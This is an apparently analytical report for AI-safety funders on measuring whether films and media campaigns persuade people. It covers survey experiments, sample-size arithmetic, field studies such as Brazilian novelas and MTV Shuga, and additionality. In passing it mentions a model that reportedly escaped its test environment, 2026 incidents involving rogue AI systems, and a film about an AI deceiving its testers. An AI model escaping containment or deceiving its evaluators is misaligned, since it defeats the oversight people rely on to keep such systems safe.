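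For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured no meaningful effect of human-sounding language, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues note that an effect could still be too small for their sample to detect, or could build up over years of reading.

On five-point scales, the warning text lowered readers' average rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. Their views on who is responsible for AI's harms and whether it will replace human workers showed little clear change.

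Hou and colleagues tested these changes only within the group that read the warning, and that test alone has the same design as the Harvard survey. But they randomly assigned people to all five groups and published every group's averages, so funders can subtract the average change among readers of the neutral texts from the change in the warning group.

| Opinion, on a five-point scale | Change after the warning text | Change after the neutral texts | Difference |
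|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The last row shows why the comparison matters. The warning probably made people more worried about losing control of AI, although their answers before and after, taken alone, suggest it made them slightly less worried. The second survey used different and more extreme statements, such as one saying that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warning.

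The comparison is also flawed because the researchers dropped people who failed a reading test on their assigned text. They dropped 3 of the 100 people given the warning but 82 of the 800 given neutral texts, so the remaining groups may differ in more than what they read. The estimated effect also depends on which neutral text is used. On loss of control, the warning's effect is 0.21 when compared with the articles about language models and 0.58 when compared with those about recommendation systems. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the warning immediately lowered people's ratings of AI's benefits and of safety testing. The size of the drop is less certain, and the experiment wasn't designed to show whether it lasted.

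### Other tests of AI risk messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI risk messages, three randomised experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

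The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, only about half as large relative to the length of the scale. That rise wasn't statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction was needed because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to look significant by chance even if none of the headlines had any effect.

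Smaller tests have given puzzling results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which people estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, saw one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. Twenty per cent raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy argument, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was also the third worst at raising their estimates.

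In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The numbers are small, and AI Impacts calls the work "scrappy", but the reversal is a warning for funders because a film's viewers will also see counterarguments, often in the comments.

Experts may be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of three readings about technological danger or an ordinary magazine article about AI, and found no significant shifts. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change. But only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the readings, or about 22 per group. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually miss a difference of half a point on a five-point scale, about the effect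 of the warning text in Hou's experiment.

Results depend on the topic as well as the method. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised AI simulations of two distant risks unrelated to AI. Compared with a placebo, the simulations shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but attitudes to science funding by only 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant. This may be because more people already had an opinion about science funding. Much of the public has now heard arguments about AI too, so an effect measured in 2024 may overestimate the effect of a film released in 2027.

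All the AI experiments above used text, while much of the money in this field goes to video. Text results are a reasonable first guess for video, since experiments on political messages have found video only slightly more persuasive than text. But a funder that spends millions of dollars on video could afford to test it directly.

### Popular messages and persuasive messages

Campaigns often choose messages by asking people which ones they like. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last, and the paper concludes that it "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

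The survey doesn't support a conclusion that strong. When people have to rank messages, one must come last even if all 18 would change minds. People may also choose messages about jobs because they already worry about jobs, in which case those messages have less room to change their views. The survey had no control group and didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which did have a control group, headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. The music argument in the AI Impacts poll is another reason to doubt that people can tell which messages will persuade them.

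Focus groups have the same limitation. In a dial test, focus group participants turn a dial up or down as they react to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with future catastrophes. It reports that this story works with both conservative and liberal men and women. The advice is useful to a scriptwriter, but it doesn't let a funder estimate how many people a finished film will persuade.

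### How much political messages usually achieve

Before believing a large result, a funder should know what similar efforts usually achieve. Political campaigns have by far the longest record of experiments. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero.

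Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed viewers' opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small for attacks and promotions, for Democrats and Republicans, and early and late in the campaign. This research therefore doesn't support a producer's claim that a better script or better timing would have made a large difference.

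The effects in the AI experiments were five to ten times larger than the presidential figures. That is plausible, because most voters in a presidential election already have a party and know the candidates. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. If it becomes one, the presidential figures will be a better guide.

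A funder can combine a test result with this kind of base rate. For example, the imagined $150,000 film about a deceptive AI system raised support for outside testing by 6 percentage points in an experiment. Suppose the experiment's standard error is 2.1 points, and comparable films raise support by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between films.

best estimate = base rate + weight × (result − base rate)

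weight = 2² ÷ (2² + 2.1²) = 0.48

This gives 2 + 0.48 × 4, or about 3.9 points. The test has nearly doubled the funder's estimate of the film's effect, but the new estimate is still well below the 6 points in the producer's report. A larger experiment would have a smaller standard error, so the funder could give its result more weight.

### How quickly the effects fade

Opinions that viewers report right after a film may not last until the next election. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact months before an election had some immediate persuasive effect, but it faded before election day. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that television advertisements in a Texas governor's race had large effects that mostly disappeared within about a week.

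Some changes last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion pieces, which shifted their policy views by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The shift was still detectable a month later. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The opinion pieces and conversations were longer and more demanding than a campaign advertisement, and a twelve-minute film may be closer to them. But the film's effect could just as easily fade as quickly as an advertisement's, and a funder won't know unless it surveys viewers again later.

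How quickly a film's effect fades can decide whether the film is worth funding. If the film's 6-point effect halves every month, only 0.75 points will remain after three months, so a film about a bill should come out shortly before the vote. Fading matters less for a film meant to recruit researchers, because the few viewers who start reading about AI safety the next day will have new reasons to stay interested.

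### Why paid participants gain more than an ordinary audience

In survey experiments, researchers usually pay people to watch or read something they might never have chosen. Hou and colleagues even excluded participants who couldn't answer questions about the text. On YouTube, many of the people an experiment would include never click on the video, and many who do soon stop watching.

The people who click also tend to be interested already. Suppose the film raises support by 9 percentage points among people who have never thought about AI testing and by 1.5 points among those who have. If 60% of the experiment's participants are in the first group, the average increase is 6 points. If only 20% of the YouTube audience is in that group, the average falls to 3 points, even if everyone watches to the end. If half of them leave before the main argument and learn nothing from the film, it falls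 to 1.5 points.

In the original estimate for this film, a 6-point effect on 500,000 viewers meant 30,000 more supporters of outside testing. A 1.5-point effect means 7,500. Every later figure in the estimate shrinks in proportion, so the 300 letters become 75.

Trials that pay people to watch a film can also understate its effect. People who choose a film may trust its presenter more or pay closer attention, and a recruitment film may work only on the unusual people who seek it out. To check, researchers can first ask participants which of several videos they would choose, then assign the videos at random. The film's effect on those who wanted to see it is a better guide to its effect on YouTube viewers than the average across all participants. Trials that vary television or radio broadcasts by region avoid more of the problem, because people watch or listen as they normally would.

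Some participants in online panels may also be AI agents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested such agents on a survey designed for humans about their understanding of AI. If a tenth of the sample were agents whose answers didn't depend on the film, a true effect of 6 points would appear as 5.4. Agents that imitate a persuaded viewer would inflate the result. That survey included a question about whether respondents had used AI tools, with a promise that an honest answer wouldn't affect their pay, but a funder shouldn't rely on honesty alone. For an important test, it may be worth paying for a panel that verifies its members' identities.

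### How many people a test needs

Small effects require large samples. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually test at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. When about half the control group supports a policy, the number needed is roughly:

people per group = 3.92 ÷ (difference in support)²

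The 3.92 is 2.8² × 0.5. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The 0.5 reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary across two groups when support is near 50%. Detecting a rise of 2 percentage points therefore requires 3.92 ÷ 0.02², or 9,800 people in each group. The last column below assumes each participant receives $5.

| True rise in support | People per group | Total people | Cost of paying them |
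|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 | $392,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | $98,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | $15,700 |
| 6 points | 1,090 | 2,180 | $10,900 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | $3,900 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Testing whether one film works better than another therefore requires far more people than testing whether either works at all, because the difference between two decent films is probably smaller than the effect of each.

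A test that is too small can also exaggerate a film's effect. With 400 people in each group, a result has to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. If the film's true effect is 2 points, the test will usually find nothing significant, but any significant rise it does find will be at least three times the true effect. A funder that sees only the tests that found a significant rise, from a dozen small studios, will greatly overestimate how persuasive films are.

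Asking the same question before and after can reduce the cost. If people's first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers cuts the required sample by about half, so the test for a 2-point rise needs about 5,000 people per group. But participants may guess what the study is about. Researchers can make this less likely by asking the first questions a few days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

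### A minimum credible test

A credible test of the film needs a control group. Half the participants, chosen at random, watch the film, and the other half watch an unrelated film of the same length. The researchers should include everyone they assigned in the comparison, even people who stopped watching, if they will still answer questions. Dropping inattentive viewers from one group would bring back the problem in Hou's experiment.

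The funder and the researchers should choose one main outcome before collecting any data and publish that choice. For this film, it could be the share of people who support a legal requirement for outside testing. They can also measure other outcomes, such as whether viewers can correctly explain how a system might deceive its testers, but they shouldn't present one of those as the main finding because the original main result was disappointing.

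The test also needs a measure of behaviour, because agreeing with a statement takes little effort. At the end, researchers could let participants write to their representative or give part of their payment to a charity, and count how many do. If 1% of the control group writes a letter, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group. That is fewer than you might expect from the table, because rare actions vary less than opinions that split a group in half. But a paid participant with the form already open is more likely to write than someone watching at home.

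Finally, the researchers should contact both groups again after at least a month, preferably in a survey that doesn't mention the film. This is the most expensive part. If a 6-point effect has faded to 3 points by then, they need about 4,360 answers per group. If 30% of the participants don't reply, they have to start with about 6,220 per group, and paying them $5 each for the first session would cost $62,200. Using participants' answers from before the film would cut that to about $32,000, not including any payment for the follow-up.

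That is a lot to spend on testing one $150,000 film, and it makes sense only if the result could change a larger decision, such as whether to fund ten more. A funder with less money can test several films against one shared control group, or leave out the follow-up and assume that part of the effect will fade. It can also skip the experiment and say that it doesn't know how many minds the film changed, which is better than citing a survey of people who watched to the end.

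## What field studies of mass media have found

Unlike most survey experiments, field studies examine programmes in real communities, sometimes for years, and many measure behaviour as well as what people say. As with *Food, Inc.*, the difficulty is finding a fair comparison.

The cleanest solution is to choose by lottery which towns get a broadcast. Without a lottery, researchers can sometimes study a network that reached different regions in different years, comparing towns that already had the signal with towns still waiting for it. If a programme starts everywhere on the same day, they can only compare places where many people watched with places where few did. Studies without a lottery usually rely on a subtraction called *difference-in-differences*:

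estimated effect = change in areas with more exposure − change in areas with less exposure

This removes any fixed difference between the areas, such as one always having been richer. But it gives the right answer only if both areas would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which economists call the *parallel trends* assumption. Nobody can check this directly, because what would have happened without the programme can't be observed.

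### When a television signal spreads slowly

Brazilian women had 6.3 children on average in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same period, the Globo television network spread across the country with its *novelas*, evening soap operas that most Brazilians watched. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one.

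La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used Globo's gradual spread across Brazil to test whether the small families in its soap operas influenced real ones. Their 2008 working paper, *Soap operas and fertility*, covers 3,659 areas between 1970 and 1991. It estimates that Globo's signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average. Two more years of schooling for women were associated with a similar drop. The effect was larger among poorer women and those over 25, and was not significant among women aged 15 to 24. Brazilian fertility fell by about a third between 1980 and 1991, so most of the decline had other causes.

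Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and Globo's arrival didn't follow earlier changes in fertility. This makes it less likely that the network simply went first to places where births were about to fall anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They found no effect from Globo's future arrival, or among women who were not of childbearing age.

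It is harder to tell whether the effect came from the novelas or from television in general. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name babies after characters in that year's novelas, so they were paying attention to them. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and think viewers responded to the novelas because they recognised their own lives in them.

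### Choosing the audience by lottery

Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the nonprofit LaBenevolencija produced *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two fictional communities in conflict. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports an experiment in 12 real communities, matched in pairs. One community in each pair, chosen at random, heard *New Dawn*, and the other heard a soap opera about health. Each month for a year, 40 adults in each community gathered to listen to four 20-minute episodes.

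*New Dawn* didn't change listeners' personal beliefs as its writers had hoped. Seven interview questions covered beliefs the programme taught, such as that violence builds up gradually. None of the answers moved significantly in the intended direction, and listeners were less likely than the others to believe that people can recover from trauma. But answers to four of the five questions about social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do, did move as intended. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after a year of the programme.

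Behaviour changed too. At the end of the year, Paluck gave each group a portable stereo and had researchers discreetly record how its members decided to share it. Someone usually proposed handing it to the local authorities. The six *New Dawn* groups raised seven dissenting proposals in total, and the six health groups raised one.

These are small numbers, and the line between norms and beliefs isn't always clear. One of the "norm" statements was that it is naive to trust, which a listener could easily take as a statement of personal belief. Agreement with some belief statements was also high in both groups, which left little room for it to rise. The study ended after a year, so it couldn't show whether the changes lasted.

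Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco ran a larger trial in Nigeria of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV. It involved 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening sites, according to *MTV Shuga*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies. Some sites showed *Shuga*, and others showed a drama with no educational message. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019) reports that *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV eight months later. Sexually transmitted infections also fell among the women. Giving some viewers extra information about their peers' attitudes made no significant difference. The drama seems to have worked mainly by informing people, whereas Paluck's results point to norms as the mechanism.

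The largest of these campaigns aimed to save children's lives. From March 2012 to January 2015, the nonprofit Development Media International (DMI) broadcast health advice on local radio in seven areas of Burkina Faso, chosen by lottery from a group of fourteen. One-minute dramas ran about ten times a day, and longer programmes filled two hours a day, five days a week. The other seven areas heard no campaign.

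*Effect of a mass radio campaign on family behaviours and child survival* (Sarrassat, Meda and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on child deaths. Among children between one month and five years old, deaths per 1,000 live births fell from 93 to 59 in the comparison areas and from 125 to 85 in the campaign areas. After adjustment for the different starting rates, the estimated risk of death was the same in both, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 22% higher in the campaign areas. But clinic visits for young children rose 35% more in the campaign areas during the first year.

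Both results can be true, because the campaign may have cut deaths by less than the trial could reliably detect. DMI had predicted a cut of 16% to 23% from the campaign's third year, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of 20%. A later modelling study estimated that the extra clinic visits and births in health facilities would have cut deaths by about 7%. Deaths were also dropping quickly everywhere, which made any effect harder to see.

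Charity evaluators disagree about how to interpret this trial. GiveWell's *We discontinued the "standout charity" designation* reports that, as of April 2021, GiveWell didn't plan to prioritise the programme further. The published study doesn't report whether clinic visits were already rising faster in the campaign areas. Parents' reports showed no increase in seeking care, which conflicts with the clinic records. With only 14 areas, a local event in one or two could also have distorted the result. Founders Pledge's *Development Media International's Childhood Survival Program* recommends the charity, based partly on the same trial and partly on trials of other media campaigns.

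The disagreement is largely about how far to trust a causal argument when only an intermediate step has been measured. An AI safety funder would face a similar question if a film led people to write more letters to politicians but produced no visible change in how those politicians voted.

### The dispute over "16 and Pregnant"

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality show about teenage mothers, premiered on MTV in June 2009. In a 2015 paper, the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine estimated that the show and its spin-offs reduced US teenage births by 4.3% in the 18 months after it premiered, which would be about a quarter of the total fall in that period.

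The show began everywhere at the same time, so Kearney and Levine compared 205 media markets, which are areas that receive the same local television stations, using MTV's ratings from the year before. They didn't use the show's own ratings because teenagers who choose to watch a show about pregnancy may already differ from those who don't. After the show began, teenage births fell faster in places where MTV had already been popular.

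Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, reproduced these results but argued that the trends weren't parallel. From 2005 to 2010, births fell by 1.9% a year among white teenagers, 2.9% among black teenagers and 6.3% among Hispanic teenagers. In the quarter of markets with the lowest MTV ratings, 7.6% of women and girls were black and 11.1% were Hispanic, compared with 20.3% and 18.1% in the quarter with the highest ratings.

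By a rough calculation, if births in each group had fallen at its national rate everywhere, births would have fallen about 0.4 percentage points a year faster in the markets that watched the most MTV, regardless of what the channel aired. The midpoints of the periods before and after the show's launch are three years apart, so the gap would grow to about 1.3%.

Kearney and Levine had adjusted for each market's racial makeup and unemployment, but they hadn't let the trend in births vary with either one. When Jaeger and colleagues let it vary with racial makeup, the estimated effect shrank to about a third of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. A more flexible adjustment that also included unemployment reduced the effect to about a tenth of its original size.

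The critics also ran placebo tests, pretending that the show had started in each of 11 quarters before it existed. In the simpler analysis, nine of the 11 tests found a statistically significant "effect", and all the estimates were roughly as large as the one for the real launch. The tests used overlapping data, and none of the results remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, so they are weaker evidence against the original finding than the count of nine suggests. Still, the method found similar drops before and after the launch, so it gives little reason to credit the show.

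In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, Kearney and Levine (2016) had already replied to an earlier draft, arguing that a failed placebo test in one earlier period doesn't rule out a real break when the show began. In their next reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, they point out that trends among white teenagers looked parallel before the launch, and that white teenagers accounted for much of the estimated effect. They also argue that the critics' adjustments could hide a real effect. MTV's popularity is correlated with a market's racial makeup, so a model that attributes changes to one may leave little for the other to explain.

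Kearney and Levine's own placebo test treated early 2008 as the show's start date. It gave an estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real show, and they saw no sign of diverging trends. But the placebo estimate had a standard error of 1.7, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.6 to 2.0. That range includes the real estimate, so the test was too imprecise to rule out the critics' explanation.

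Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, use this dispute to warn against that kind of inference. Failing to find a difference in earlier trends doesn't prove there was none, and even parallel trends may not continue. Kahn-Lang and Lang want researchers to explain why the areas differed to begin with, and why the same reason wouldn't also affect later changes.

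The two sides also disagree about whether the show got people thinking about birth control. Kearney and Levine cite tweets from viewers who said the show made them want to use contraception. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found no positive link between the show and related searches or tweets once they included periods without new episodes.

The critics have the better argument about the 4.3% figure, though the show may still have prevented some births. Kearney and Levine acknowledge that their results would be stronger if they held up in every alternative analysis. The Brazilian study is more convincing because Globo reached different places at different times, so a single national event such as a recession is less likely to explain its result. A funder loses that advantage if it releases a film everywhere on the same day.

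### What the stronger results share

In several of these studies, people were exposed to the message repeatedly. Brazilians could watch novelas most evenings for years, Rwandan listeners met monthly for a year, and the radio campaign in Burkina Faso lasted almost three years. A single film can also change behaviour, but perhaps not for long. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen studied *An Inconvenient Truth*, Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. He compared purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments for emissions cuts elsewhere, near cinemas that showed the film with purchases farther away.

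In the two months after the film's release, offset purchases rose 50% more in postal areas within ten miles of a showing than in areas farther away. At other times, purchases in the two sets of areas followed similar patterns, so the difference is less likely to reflect interest that was already growing where the film played. But there was little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later, which an evaluator who stopped after two months would have missed.

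The clearest changes also involved concrete actions that individuals could take on their own. A viewer can take an HIV test or buy an offset without waiting for a majority to agree. Occasional actions may be easier to change than daily habits. GiveWell grouped draft results from halfway through the Burkina Faso trial and found that reported rates of seeking medical help had risen 8.8 percentage points more in the campaign areas than elsewhere, while sanitation and hygiene had improved no more. This contrast is tentative because the final survey didn't confirm the rise in seeking help.

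Births, clinic visits and purchases are also more practical to study because they leave records. Changes in political opinion may be just as common but harder to find. A handful of studies can't establish which conditions are necessary. *Shuga* viewers were still more likely to get tested eight months after a fairly short series, so an effect can last without years of exposure.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

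A YouTube channel with regular viewers can provide repeated exposure, which a twelve-minute film can't do alone. Recruitment most resembles the private, concrete behaviour in these studies, because a viewer can apply to a training programme without anyone else changing their mind. The *Shuga* trial is therefore a better precedent for a recruitment series with a link to an application form than for a campaign to pass a law.

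None of these field studies shows a broadcast producing a collective decision such as a law. A woman who has fewer children changes her own life, but someone who writes to a senator about AI will see no benefit unless many other people act and the senator listens. A campaign that persuades 40% of the people it needs may get 40% of the letters and still fail to get the law passed.

Paluck's findings are still relevant, because people may be more willing to act together if they think others approve. A film could show ordinary people raising concerns about AI with their representatives, and an evaluator could ask viewers whether they think their neighbours would do the same. But the Rwandan listeners heard the programme together and could see one another's reactions, while someone watching alone on a phone sees much less of how others respond.

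### A staggered release that a funder could buy

A funder can create the kind of comparison that Kearney and Levine lacked. Suppose the makers of the imagined $150,000 film about a deceptive AI system choose 60 American media markets with a total of 20 million adults. They pair markets with similar populations, politics and past letter-writing, then toss a coin to decide which market in each pair gets the film first. The first market gets it in September, through local television, screenings and targeted online advertising, and the second gets it ten weeks later. Until then, the film stays off public websites, and the later markets serve as the comparison group.

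The smallest difference the funder could reliably detect is roughly:

detectable difference = 2.8 × *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of markets in each group, and *s* is the standard deviation, across markets, of the change in the outcome. The 2.8 again stands for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With 30 markets in each group, the detectable difference is about 0.72 × *s*. Good pairing would make it somewhat smaller.

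Suppose all of the film's 500,000 viewers live in the first 30 markets, where they make up 5% of adults. If the film raises support for outside testing by 6 percentage points among them, average support in those markets rises by only 0.3 points. The table assumes that the funder surveys 100 people per market before the release and another 100 afterwards, and that true changes in support vary by 2 points between markets. It also assumes that changes in the number of letters have a standard deviation of 8.

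| Outcome | Smallest detectable difference | Possible effect of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Support for outside testing among all adults | 5.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Letters about the bill, per market | 5.8 letters | 10 letters if it prompts 300 in total, or 2.5 if it prompts 75 |

The survey would cost $60,000 at $5 per interview and would almost certainly miss the effect. Even if the funder could interview every adult, normal differences between markets would hide any effect smaller than about 1.4 points. The funder would do better to count letters, which would be cheap if the organisations that run letter-writing tools shared their totals by postal code. It would need to count every letter about the bill, including those that didn't come through the film's link, so that the comparison shows how many letters the film added to those people would have written anyway.

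The test would be weaker if the film spread to the later markets before its release there. In Burkina Faso, about half the women surveyed in part of one comparison area said they had heard the campaign, and the researchers left that part out of the halfway analysis. If viewers shared the film online and it had half its effect in the later markets, the difference would fall from 10 letters to 5, which is too small to detect reliably. The funder should therefore ask people in both groups whether they have seen the film.

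The number of markets matters more than the number of viewers. FLI's campaign starts in five states, which would be too few for a strong comparison even if they had been chosen at random. Sixty markets are enough to study letters, but not whether a bill passes, because Congress makes only one decision on it. The funder could instead count how many representatives from each group of markets publicly support the bill. If each group contained 100 House districts and 10% of representatives would have supported the bill anyway, the film would have to raise support to about 25% for the funder to detect the change reliably.

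The design also can't measure effects that appear after the second release, because by then every market has the film. To measure what effect remains after a year, the funder would have to withhold the film from some markets for that long. That delay may be acceptable for a recruitment series, but it makes little sense for a film about a bill that Congress will vote on in October.

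## Estimating what would have happened without the grant

A staggered release can show what a film changed, but not whether the film needed the grant. To estimate what a grant added, a funder has to ask whether, without it, someone would have made the work, whether its audience would have encountered the same ideas, and whether public opinion would have shifted.

Each question needs its own evidence. The applicant's finances and other donors' plans help to show whether the film would exist without the grant. Viewing habits help to show whether its audience would have heard the same argument on another channel. To estimate how far opinion would have moved anyway, the funder needs a comparison with people who haven't seen the film. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a film that nobody else would fund might still reach only people who already watch similar channels.

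### Additionality in the Green Book

Governments have long had this problem with subsidies, because a firm may take public money for something it was going to do anyway. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to compare their options with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue.

The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Economic appraisal glossary and abbreviations* defines an impact as *additional* if it would not have occurred without the intervention. Results that would have happened anyway are *deadweight*, a term that Designing Buildings Wiki's *Deadweight* traces through earlier editions of the *Green Book*. The 2026 edition also defines displacement, substitution and leakage, mainly for proposals aimed at a particular place. All four terms can be adapted to outreach.

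| Term | Meaning in public spending | Equivalent for a film about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight | Results that would have happened without the subsidy | Viewing of a film that another donor would have funded |
| Displacement | Gains in one place offset by losses nearby, as when a subsidy draws businesses from the next town | Viewing taken from comparable channels |
| Substitution | Firms swap one type of labour for another to get the subsidy, without producing more | A studio moves its animators to the funded film from an AI film it was already making |
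| Leakage | Effects that spread outside the target area | A film meant for American voters finds most of its audience abroad |

The UK government's *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023) examined about 100 past housing projects and found that deadweight hadn't been significant in many of them, apparently because officials had checked beforehand whether the developer could go ahead without help. The deadweight it did find mainly concerned when developers built and what they built.

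Displacement was harder to measure, so the researchers looked at house prices near each project. Prices fell in 38% of cases, which could discourage other builders, but rose in 44%, perhaps because the new homes made the area more attractive. The falls were clearer where developers were already building a lot. A popular video about AI could also take viewers from other AI channels or send them new ones, and losses seem more likely when there are already many such channels. A funder could check by asking comparable channels for their viewing figures before and after the release.

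### What a $200,000 grant adds

Suppose a funder is considering a $200,000 grant for a film and expects people to watch it for a total of 100,000 hours. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that another donor would pay if it refused, and that 30% of the viewing would replace time spent watching similar channels.

additional share = (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%

Only 28,000 of the 100,000 hours are additional, so the cost rises from $2 per hour viewed to $7.14 per additional hour. This assumes that the other donor would have funded the same film at the same time, and that an hour lost by similar channels was worth as much as an hour spent on this film. Hours that people would otherwise have spent watching cookery videos don't count as displaced, because they wouldn't have learned about AI from those videos.

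The calculation also leaves out the other donor's money. If the funder pays for the film, a donor who would otherwise have paid has $200,000 to spend on something else. Let *v* be the value of that other project relative to the film's:

additional share, including freed money = 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × *v*)

| What the other donor does with the money | *v* | Additional share | Cost per additional hour |
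|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful for AI safety | 0 | 28% | $7.14 |
| Funds something half as good | 0.5 | 49% | $4.08 |
| Funds something equally good | 1 | 70% | $2.86 |

In the last row, the other donor's interest no longer reduces the value of the grant, because their money goes to an equally good project instead. If that project is better than the film, the grant is worth even more. But *v* should include only what the donor's next grant would add, after the same deductions for deadweight and displacement.

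The funder can then calculate what the *Green Book* calls a switching value, which is how far an assumption would have to change before the project stopped being worth its cost. Suppose the funder will pay up to $5 per additional hour, so the grant must add at least 40,000 hours. If the other donor's freed money does no good, the grant is worth making only if the chance that another donor would have paid is below about 43%. If the freed money does half as much good as the film, that threshold rises to about 86%. Finding out what the other donor would do with the money therefore matters more than deciding whether the chance is 50% or 70%.

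Applicants are a poor source for the 60% estimate, since few will tell a funder that they don't need its money. The funder can learn more from what happened to projects it narrowly rejected. If 12 of 20 such films were released within a year anyway, 60% is a reasonable starting point, although the films the funder accepts are probably a little more attractive to other donors. The funder can also ask those donors whether they would support the film, before anyone has committed.

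Some funders already make this kind of adjustment. Coefficient Giving supports organisations that persuade people to donate to effective charities, and ten of them raised about $14 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving estimated a return of about five times its spending, after adjusting for the quality of the charities and for what would have happened anyway. It still plans to commission research to improve its counterfactual estimates, even though donations are much easier to trace than opinions.

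### Would opinion have moved anyway?

In 2026, many events that could have changed Americans' views of AI happened close together. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe months of incidents involving rogue AI systems, followed by a public backlash and heavy election spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to most AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million. One of its new pro-safety rivals announced $4 million in spending, and another gave $3 million to a group backing a single candidate. Staff resigned publicly from AI companies over safety. *The AI Doc* came to streaming services in September, and a Hollywood drama about OpenAI, *Artificial*, was out by mid-October. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that AI company leaders were calling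 for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in major political races.

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before autumn 2026, so a poll showing that view is weak evidence that a campaign run that autumn had any effect. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans' views of AI were souring. Both polls predate the summer's incidents. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar figure for late September, 64% of 2,140 adults.

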